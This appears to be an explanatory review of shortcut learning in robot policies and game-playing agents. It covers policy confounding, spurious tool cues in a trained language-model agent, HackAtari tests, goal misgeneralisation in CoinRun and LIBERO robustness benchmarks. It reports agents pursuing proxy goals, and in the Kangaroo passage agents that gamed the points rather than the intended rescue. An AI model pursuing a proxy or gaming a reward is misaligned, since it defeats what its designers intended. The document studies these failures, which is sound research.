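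I = 2 × 1/2 × log₂[(1/2) / (1/4)] = 1 bit

and the cloth settles the task completely. Now exchange a quarter of each, so that a quarter of the cups stand on white and a quarter of the plates on blue. The usual combinations have probability 3/8 each and the unusual ones 1/8 each, which gives

I = 2 × 3/8 × log₂[(3/8) / (1/4)] + 2 × 1/8 × log₂[(1/8) / (1/4)] ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

Training can now favour a policy that follows the instruction, because that policy is right in all of the demonstrations, while one that relies on the cloth is right in only 75% of them.

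Variety within each sub-dataset helps in a different way. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or backgrounds in common, Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information by the average of the entropies of u and v, and get

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and backgrounds inside the two sub-datasets. With one task and one background in each, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common backgrounds in each, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The mutual information itself is still 1 bit, because every background still gives away its sub-dataset. But that now leaves four possible tasks instead of one, so the background no longer determines what the robot should do.

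The paper also gives an upper limit for sub-datasets that overlap, but the proof holds only if the shared tasks and backgrounds are equally common in both. Suppose one laboratory records cups 85% of the time and, independently, uses a blue cloth 85% of the time, while another does each 15% of the time. The formula puts the limit at zero, but the pooled recordings are almost exactly the mixture in the example above, which had 0.19 bits. Having every combination somewhere in the data therefore doesn't prevent a correlation between task and background if the proportions are uneven.

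*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a dataset in which the background partly predicts the correct movement. The robot has to pull a lone book horizontally and a stacked book vertically. Of the 120 demonstrations, 60 show a lone book against a white background, 20 show a stack against white, and 40 show a stack against a dark background. The data includes the correct movement for a stack against white, but three quarters of the white scenes show the horizontal pull. A policy may therefore ignore the stack and pull horizontally whenever the background is white.

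Xing and colleagues tested their theory on LIBERO tasks in which the arm puts a bowl on a plate. Half the training data paired one set of bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired different positions with different angles. The test paired each set of positions with the other half's angles. When the angles varied too little within each half, or differed too much between the halves, the models never succeeded on the test. When the ranges were wider or closer together, the models began to succeed, and they stopped attempting the wrong task before they learned to complete the right one. One of the three models, π0, showed the same failure despite earlier training on large robot datasets. Varying the bowl's position helped the two models that received instructions but not the third, which worked from images alone.

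The researchers also suggest why a policy might learn the background and not the instruction when both predict the task. Instructions in different sub-datasets use similar wording, while the images look very different, and a larger difference has more influence on early learning. For example, a linear model ω₁u + ω₂v could be trained to output +1 for cups and −1 for plates, where the instruction is u = ±1, the background is v = ±3, and the two always have the same sign in training. If both weights start at zero and the model learns by gradient descent, the background's weight grows three times as fast. Training ends at ω₁ = 0.1 and ω₂ = 0.3, which gives the correct output of 1 for a cup on its usual background. For a cup on the plates' background, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model chooses the plate. Real policies are not linear, so this example illustrates the idea more than it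 supports it.

### Habits the agent creates for itself

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and its own behaviour determines what data it collects. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that such an agent can create a misleading cue that was not there when training started.

In one example, the agent begins at the left of a small maze and sees a green or purple signal. It has to walk to the right and enter the goal of the same colour. The agent receives a reward of +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it.

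At first the agent wanders and may end up anywhere after either signal. It can't tell the signal's colour from its location, so it has to remember the colour. Then it learns the shortest routes, which go up after green and down after purple. Now whenever it is on the upper route, the signal must have been green, so it can forget the colour and go by location without losing any reward. If the two signals are equally common, the agent's own policy has raised the mutual information between location and signal from 0 to 1 bit.

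Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent takes into account, where s includes what it could remember. Let R^π(Φ(s), a) be the reward that Φ(s) and an action a predict when the agent follows its policy π. Then π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if there is a similar mismatch in predicting the next state. The operator *do* comes from the study of causation. It means setting Φ(s) by hand and considering every state that fits, including states the agent never visits under π. Suppose Φ(s) is the location alone. Under the settled policy, arriving at the green goal always brings +1. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward can be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

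To test this, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. The agent could have reached the same places in the original maze, so one that remembered the signal would still find the right goal. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's rollouts. Scores on the ice improved at first, then fell as the agents settled into their routes. The researchers also changed only the remembered signal and confirmed that the trained policy ignored it.

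The agent's location in this maze is relevant to the task, but in another example the agent sees both its location and a clock that has no bearing on the reward. Once the agent follows the same route every time, it can tell its location from the clock and could choose every move by the time alone. A single delay would then mistime all its later moves. Suau and colleagues analyze this example only in theory, but they cite earlier experiments in which game-playing agents relied on the game's timer or on clouds in the background.

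A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (2025), contrasts policy confounding with the misleading correlations in imitation learning, which the agent does not create. It is still unknown how often policy confounding occurs outside such small mazes, and Suau and colleagues did not include realistic settings in their study.

### A cue for a tool the agent had learned to use

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs that agents rely more on misleading cues as they get better at a task. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to answer questions with two tools, web search and a Python interpreter. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful.

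The researchers added irrelevant text, such as a tag resembling a web index number, to every factual question. They then gave the trained agent maths problems with and without the tag. On one set of school problems, its web search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 points. Two other cues associated with search raised the rate by 20.1 and 9.5 points on the same problems. In agents trained without any cue, the difference was below 2 points.

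The reverse experiment had little effect. Yang and colleagues added cues that looked like code to the maths problems and then tested the agent on factual questions. Its Python use rose by at most 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 points in the same test for an agent trained without the cue.

Yang and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to competence. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. The training method may explain how competence leads to the asymmetry. It generates eight answers to each question and reinforces those that do better than the rest. If searching helps, the reinforced answers will tend to include searches, and the tag is present every time. If using Python makes no difference to success, no consistent habit forms for a cue to become attached to.

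But competence was not enough, because a cue also had to suit the tool. When the researchers put the code-like cues on the factual questions, the agent still learned to search well, but the cues raised its search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The evidence that competence matters comes from comparing two tools that also differ in other ways, with one training run per condition. A stronger test would train the agent until it had also mastered Python, then check whether the code-like cues began to work.

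This barely shows in the agent's final answers. On the harder maths problems, the web-index tag raised the search rate from 2.7% to 22.6%, yet accuracy was 53.4% with the tag and 54.0% without it. The agent could make a pointless search and still solve the problem, so rewarding correct answers did little to discourage the search. Yang and colleagues then had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary. The agent earned one point for a correct answer and lost half a point for each unnecessary call. With this penalty, no cue changed the search rate on maths problems by more than 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy did not suffer.

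### What more data would change

More demonstrations of the same kind do not resolve underspecification, because the shortcut also works on the new ones. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations, with the same number of training steps each time. The success rate on the original tasks was at least 90% in all three cases. The table shows the success rate after the researchers swapped the positions of objects.

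| LIBERO suite | 25% of the data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 53.6% | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Object | 39.6% | 35.8% | 23.8% |
| Goal | 36.0% | 40.8% | 40.2% |
| Long | 14.4% | 15.2% | 15.2% |

The decline on Object may be partly chance, since each figure comes from one training run, but the scores do not improve steadily, as they would if the only problem were a shortage of data. On a real arm, four times as many demonstrations in the same layout raised success at unfamiliar positions only from 1 in 50 trials to 3 in 50. Practice by trial and error raised success during training from about 80% to 88%, but left every score on swapped objects or changed instructions within 4 points of its earlier value. The data lack cases where the same instruction requires a different movement and the scene shows which one. Chen and colleagues designed their own training method to supply these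 cases.

Adding recordings to fragmented data can weaken a shortcut or strengthen it, depending on what they connect. Xing and colleagues trained π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed from the left, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed from the right. When they switched the cameras, it succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both sides, success rose to 75%, even though the first two objects still appeared from only one side each in training. In simulation, raising the number of camera angles from two to ten had the opposite effect. Each of the ten tasks now had its own angle, so the angle alone identified the task, and success on tasks filmed from swapped angles dropped to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* notes that more data help only when they introduce "the relevant variation".

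An agent that collects its own data can get worse with more practice, as the PPO agents did on the ice. Suau and colleagues found that learning from older experience protects against this. A deep Q-network, the kind of agent that did best in the original PHYRE tests, learns from a store of its past moves. It kept succeeding on the ice when the store held 100,000 moves, but its score fell when the store held only 10,000, because moves from its settled routes had replaced those from its early exploration. The smaller store was enough if the agent kept making 10% of its moves at random. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's moves with random ones also worked in this maze, but not in one where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

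Counterexamples also weakened the tool cues. Yang and colleagues varied how often one cue, an instruction about answer format, appeared with factual questions rather than maths problems. When all the training questions with the cue were factual, the cue raised the search rate on the harder maths problems by 21.7 points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% were factual, and zero at 70%. The exact threshold is uncertain because there was only one run at each level. Adding more questions that always pair the cue with the same tool would not help. If competence is what allows the agent to learn to rely on the cue, these questions could strengthen that reliance by making the agent better at using the tool.

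## Do game-playing agents still succeed when the game is made easier?

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, is the most widely used benchmark for game-playing agents. It runs games written for the Atari 2600, an early home console, and the agent's reward is the points it scores. In 2015 a deep Q-network learned many of these games from the screen alone, and by 2020 agents had scored above human level on all of them. Researchers normally trained and tested an agent on exactly the same game.

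The early benchmark was also deterministic, so the same button presses always produced the same game. An agent could in principle score well by replaying a memorised sequence without looking at the screen. In 2018 Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* to prevent this. At each step, with a probability of usually 0.25, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent chose. A sequence of 20 moves, each different from the one before, then has a 0.75²⁰ chance of running as planned, or about 0.3%.

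Sticky actions force an agent to react to the screen, but it may still react to the wrong thing, or have learned only the levels it trained on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) cite maze experiments in which sticky actions often failed to stop agents from memorising levels. They designed a game called CoinRun, in which a program generates as many levels as the researchers want. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right.

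The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeably even with 16,000. They did best when every training attempt used a new level, about two million in total. Some of the researchers later built Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that also generate their own levels.

The coin is at the far right of every CoinRun level, so testing an agent on any number of these levels cannot show whether it looks for the coin.

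### Why an easier game is a sharper test

Suppose an agent has learned to cross a busy road, and its score halves when the cars go faster. It may have been following a shortcut, or it may have the right strategy but be too slow. A lower score when the cars stop is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because crossing then requires no new skill.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built HackAtari, a large set of tests based on this idea. The source code of the games is not public, so they alter the console's memory while a game runs. For example, they make the opponent in *Pong* stand still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. They read the ball's horizontal speed from memory to detect its direction, then overwrite the opponent's position with its previous value. The first version, described in *HackAtari*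 (2024), had 50 changes to 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224 changes to over 33 games.

Some changes affect only appearance, such as a boxer's colour. Others remove dangers or stop things moving. Changes to *Space Invaders* shift the shields by one or three pixels, which people often fail to notice. Not every change makes the game easier. One version of *Bank Heist* adds police cars that chase the player constantly, and one version of *Ms. Pac-Man* has a different maze.

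Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the originals, using one of six learning algorithms: the deep Q-network, three variants of it, PPO and IMPALA. For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games, first in its original form and then with a change. The table gives scores before and after some of these changes.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
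|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Frostbite*: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| *Seaquest*: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| *Pong*: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
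| *Boxing*: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Since the games use different scales, the researchers also calculate a relative change. If M is a player's score and R is the score from pressing buttons at random, then

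change = [(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

In *Freeway*, random play scores 0 in the original game and about 0.5 when the cars are stopped. PPO's change is therefore about −77%, while people roughly doubled their score (+99%).

When the games were modified to make them easier, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 that people also played, and the other algorithms did worse. People scored higher on 13 of the 15, slightly lower on *Bank Heist*, and clearly lower on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Those last two were the games whose changes were least obviously simplifications.

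IMPALA is a partial exception. Its average score on the changed games stayed above that of expert human players, and stopping the cars did not hurt its performance. Blüml and colleagues conclude that network design matters more than the learning algorithm. Their evidence is unclear, because they describe PPO's network as older and simpler in one place and as like IMPALA's in another.

They also tested *object-centred* agents, which receive information about the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of the raw picture. As expected, colour changes hardly affected them. The best of these agents, which choose their moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game plays still caused large drops for object-centred agents, which are given the objects' positions but not which objects matter.

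### How good is the human comparison?

People always played the changed game after at least 25 minutes on the original, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They were also told on the instruction page for *Freeway* that the cars would be stopped, whereas the agents had no warning. Practice could easily explain the small rises in *Pong* and *Boxing*, where the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in *Kangaroo* on its own.

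The people were also beginners. PPO outscored them on 12 of the 15 original games, and its score of −15 in the changed *Pong* was not much worse than their −12. In *Boxing*, people scored about the same as random play both before and after the change, so they had little skill to lose. The study supports the claim that people usually maintained or improved their level of play when the game became easier and most agents did not, which is narrower than the claim in its title.

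### What the Pong agents were tracking

In *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. In an earlier paper, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions a person can read as a series of tests on objects and distances. One of their *Pong* agents chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

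An agent can watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the game moves that paddle to follow the ball. Their heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be more reliable to watch.

The researchers then hid the opponent, which continued to play. Their readable agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to about the level of random play. The researchers had also made importance maps for the ordinary networks, showing which parts of a picture influence a network's choice. These maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they had not revealed the problem.

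When Delfosse and colleagues retrained the readable agent without information about the opponent, it could play both versions of the game. Winning therefore doesn't require seeing the opponent, so the test is fair. A lazier opponent causes trouble for an agent that relies on the opponent's position, because that position becomes misleading once the opponent stops following the ball. IMPALA's score barely fell in that test, so it probably relied on the opponent much less.

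The drop was more extreme in *Kangaroo*, where scores fell from thousands to zero, but it had a different cause. According to the manual, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to do that. They were maximising the actual score, not mistaking a cue for the goal, and HackAtari removed the monkeys that supplied the points. This is closer to the specification gaming of the flipped Lego block than to the *Pong* agents' use of the wrong paddle. The agents' collapse in *Seaquest* without enemies may have a similar cause.

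### Searching for a wall colour

Researchers can be more certain about a cue if they plant it themselves. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers trained a simulated robot to find named objects, such as a fridge or a bed, in three-room houses (*Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, 2024). In all 20 training houses, the kitchen had red walls, the bedroom green and the living room blue. The robot then searched houses with new layouts.

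With the usual colours, the agent found the object in 68% of attempts. When the researchers repainted only the room that contained the object, success fell to 30%. The repainting was irrelevant to the task, because the fridge was still in the kitchen and looked the same as before.

The robot might have scored lower because the rooms were unfamiliar, not because it was searching for a colour. To test this, the researchers repainted some houses so that the colour that used to mark the target's room appeared on the walls of a different room, and others so that it appeared nowhere. If the robot was searching for the colour, it should go to the wrong room in the first group of houses.

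The robot succeeded least often in houses where the old colour had moved to another room, and it also gave up sooner there. In one example, it had to find something in the bedroom but went to a living room with green walls and ended the search there. When the colour was absent, it wandered through much of the house before failing. General confusion would not obviously explain why searches were shorter only in the houses where the colour had moved.

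Hoftijzer and colleagues also found a way to weaken the shortcut without repainting the training houses. Their robot's vision system encodes pictures and phrases as comparable lists of numbers. During training, they took the difference between the lists for two phrases, such as "blue wall" and "green wall", and added it to the list for what the robot saw. In a second version of the robot, this reduced success in the original colours from 45% to 39%, but raised it from 14% to 30% when the target's room was repainted.

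### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, which gives agents an unintended cue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

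The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a changed environment but uses them to pursue something other than the goal it was trained for. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over reward functions R the agent might be pursuing. Each term is the prior plausibility of R times the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The second sum does the same for policies d that pursue nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). An agent that clears every pit on its way past the coin is more likely to be pursuing some reward function, while one that falls into the first pit better fits a policy with no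 particular goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated the sums only for a small grid world. For CoinRun, they inferred the goal from further tests, which favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

Counting the coins collected would be misleading here, because an agent running to the right hits many of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

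A little variety in training can break this habit. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. A second team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. A similar habit was harder to break in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. Even when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, agents continued to head for the corner until the region was quite large.

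Agents can learn a misleading goal even when it matches the reward imperfectly. In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and every chest required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

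### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. It seemed to have learned to go to the yellow object rather than to the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why agents preferred the gem to the line. They first found that the test was flawed, because shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made the lines vanish about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used smaller mazes without dead ends, which cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. Most agents still preferred the gem after these changes.

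The faster training made it possible to study over 1,000 agents in more than 10 million episodes. A computer stores a picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Training does not favor any of these options.

Suppose an agent uses only the green channel, and the background is black. Given a yellow gem and a red line, the agent goes to the gem because it is the only object that shows up in that channel. The agent would also go to a green line, so it has not learned to look for yellow specifically, although its choice of the gem looks to an observer like a preference for colour over shape.

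To test this, the researchers trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as expected if the explanation is right. Agents' preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line.

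One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape probably had some influence on it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also attribute only part of the behaviour to the colour channels.

These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. Training with a different seed could reverse an agent's preference without changing how well it reached the yellow line. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a single agent is therefore weak evidence of what the same training procedure will produce next time.

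### What a drop in score proves

A drop in score shows that the agent's rule fails on the changed game, but not which cue the agent relied on, or even that a misleading cue was responsible. The change may have removed the agent's source of points, as in *Kangaroo*, or made the game harder, as the police cars probably did in *Bank Heist*. Atari agents also usually receive the screen in shades of grey, so after a colour change, a red boxer that people recognise at once may look to the agent much like something else in the ring. The *Pong*, wall-colour and maze studies are more informative because each tested a particular cue and predicted what the agent would do.

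*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which lets researchers make changes that HackAtari could not, such as moving the ladders in *Kangaroo*. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again scored lower under most changes, including simplifications and visual changes that did not affect gameplay. Some of the same researchers worked on HackAtari, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper warns that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, and recommends reporting results separately for each kind of change.

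One could object that these tests are unfair, because the network was trained to score points in a single game, which it did, and not to generalise. People already know what cars and ladders are before they play, while the network has only ever seen one version of the road. The network may also have created some of its misleading cues itself by always playing in the same way, an effect called policy confounding.

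This reply is a reasonable defence of the training methods. PPO did what it was designed to do, and its failure on a changed game does not rule out that it could have learned a better rule from more varied training. But if the training did not require the agent to generalise, a superhuman score at *Pong* is evidence of skill at one version of *Pong*, not of an ability to work out where a ball is going.

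The reply that agents never had to generalise is weaker for CoinRun, whose designers built it to measure generalisation. Its agents learned to cope with new arrangements of pits and monsters, but not with a coin in a new place.

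## Do robot policies cope when the objects are moved?

Like CoinRun, the benchmark that researchers use most for vision-language-action models lets a policy do well without looking for its target. This benchmark, LIBERO, was released in 2023 and simulates household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet or orange juice in a basket. It has 130 tasks, and people recorded 50 demonstrations of each. Most studies test policies on 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary where things are, which object to pick up and what to do with it, respectively, while the tasks in Long take several steps. A policy usually gets 50 attempts at each task, or 2,000 in all, and the simulator checks whether each one succeeded.

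Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, compared LIBERO's test tasks with its training tasks. The instruction, surroundings, objects and rule for success are the same, and only the starting positions differ, by shifts too small to notice. LIBERO is therefore close to the example of the cup on its mark. Many models now score above 90% on it, but those scores can't show whether the models would find an object somewhere else.

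### Five ways to change a task

LIBERO-PRO keeps LIBERO's scenes and changes one thing at a time:

- *Appearance:* the objects get a different colour, texture or size.
- *Wording:* a paraphrase replaces the instruction.
- *Surroundings:* the task takes place on a different table.
- *Position:* objects swap places.
- *Task:* the robot has to do something else in a familiar scene.

The first three are nuisance changes, at least in intention, because the required movement stays the same. The last two are counterfactual changes.

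Zhou and colleagues also describe single rollouts in which a robot had to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they changed only the instruction, to "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movement as before and picked up the dressing.

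The researchers don't report how often these cases occurred, and some are weaker evidence than they seem. No training demonstration showed what to do when the target is missing, so a policy had no chance to learn to stop. A nonsense instruction doesn't require any particular action, so carrying out the usual task isn't clearly wrong. In the Object suite, ignoring the instruction also doesn't lower a policy's success rate, because the scene alone identifies the task. Success rates on tasks that have a right answer are better evidence.

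The table shows such rates for four models, averaged over the four suites. The rates come from the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard, which Singh and Kanjilal reproduce in *RageVLA* (2026). OpenVLA and π0 are older than π0.5, and X-VLA is smaller.

| Model | Appearance | Wording | Surroundings | Position | Task | Official total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
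| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| X-VLA | 79% | 97% | – | 1% | 7% | 46% |

OpenVLA's total of 52% is almost the same as π0.5's and well above π0's, yet OpenVLA scored zero in every suite when objects swapped places or the task changed. The total doesn't show this because it weights all five kinds of change equally, and three of them don't alter the required movement. A policy that perfectly replayed its training movements could score 100% on those three and 0% on the other two, for a total of 60%, which is higher than any model's in the table. A harmonic mean of the two groups' scores, like the one in the PerturBot score, would give such a policy zero.

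### How far can the object move?

In the swap test, the distance an object moves depends on which objects change places. LIBERO-PRO also includes a graded test for the Object suite, in which the object to be picked up moves 7 to 35 cm along one axis of the table. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on it, with 200 rollouts at each distance.

| Distance moved | Success along the first axis | Success along the second axis |
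|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 succeeded in 60% of rollouts when the object was moved 14 cm, which suggests that it corrects its movement by sight. A robot that repeated a fixed reach would fail once the object moved beyond the gripper's tolerance, which was a few centimetres in the cup example. But π0.5 lost nearly all its success by 28 cm, so it cannot locate the object wherever it is on the table. These results fit the earlier argument that training on nearly identical layouts rewards little beyond small corrections.

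Zhou and colleagues wrote that the arm goes to the memorised place even when the object is moved only slightly. This description fits OpenVLA and π0 better. Their success collapsed once the object had moved more than 0.2 of the benchmark's units, or about 14 cm in the released files.

Some of the failures at the largest distances were unavoidable. At 35 cm along the first axis, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the second axis, a 28 cm move leaves one task with its basket beyond the table's edge. At 35 cm, four tasks have this problem and the file for a fifth doesn't load. When Singh and Kanjilal excluded these rollouts, π0.5 still scored 0% at 35 cm along both axes. The remaining tasks were possible, since a policy trained on rearranged demonstrations solved 83% of them along the first axis and 52% along the second.

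### Seven more kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of conditions, using 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks. The variants change the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise and the layout of the objects.

The next table compares three models from the original study with a newer one. The newer one comes from *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which trained a compact policy to predict both how the camera's view will change and what the arm should do. The scores are for the largest version tested on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with improved training and an added wrist camera.

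| Kind of change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | La-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% | 86.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% | 61.4% |
| Wording | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% | 92.1% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 97.4% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% | 74.9% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 94.6% |
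| Object layout | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% |

The 2025 finding that most policies fail when the camera angle changes no longer holds for the best ones. Distorting the training images helped a great deal; without it, the smallest policy from Clémente and colleagues scored 13 points lower on LIBERO-Plus. Changing the arm's starting pose remains the hardest change in the table, and it also requires a different movement.

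The layout score combines variants that add irrelevant objects with variants that move the target, so it doesn't isolate how well a policy copes with moved objects. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, adding objects lowered several models' scores slightly, while moving the target lowered them much more. A model could therefore have a layout score of 82% and still do poorly when the target is moved.

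In another test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts, but they almost never did when the wrist camera was blacked out too. The researchers conclude that the wrist camera supplies stable close-up information. That is probably right, but an arm that reached for the usual place and used the wrist camera only for the last few centimetres could produce the same result.

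### Do the policies listen?

Fei and colleagues' table shows that rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average and by 50 for OpenVLA. Those drops are too large to support their claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

When OpenVLA-OFT was given a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on the Object suite, and a significant drop was reported only on Long. The Object result is expected when the scene identifies the task. The lack of a significant drop on Goal is harder to explain, because the Goal tasks share a scene, and Lian and colleagues' model, trained without instructions, mostly failed on them.

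The goal-replacement test is more informative than the tests with blank and nonsense instructions because its instruction had a clear meaning and required a different action. The researchers changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in the scene, and changed the rule for success to match. Success fell nearly to zero. In the rollouts they examined, the robot still tended to carry out the original task.

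### A test that gave the wrong instruction

A bug caused many of the near-zero scores on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks. Those scores had looked like the strongest evidence that robots repeat what they have learned.

Each task has a file containing the instruction and the rule for success. LIBERO-PRO changes both when it creates a new task but keeps the old file name. The software that loads the task takes the instruction from that name, so the policy receives the old instruction while the simulator scores the new task. In an example from *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the robot receives the instruction "turn on the stove" but succeeds only if the stove is off, so a robot that followed the instruction would always fail.

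The researchers fixed the bug and tested π0.5 again on three suites. Singh and Kanjilal cite a separate retest on all four suites, which they found in a discussion thread among the benchmark's users and did not repeat.

| Suite | Leaderboard | Old instruction (*Faster and Better?*) | Right instruction (*Faster and Better?*) | Right instruction (discussion thread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 53% |
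| Object | 1% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10% |
| Goal | 0% | 8.6% | 20.0% | 22% |
| Long | 1% | – | – | 18% |

The thread's average is 26%, compared with 1% on the leaderboard. Its results are within two points of the other team's on every suite that both measured, which makes them stronger evidence than an informal thread would normally provide. Nobody has established which instructions each model on the leaderboard received, but the bug probably affected the π0.5 entry, because π0.5's total in the thread was 54% with the old instructions, close to its leaderboard total of 53%.

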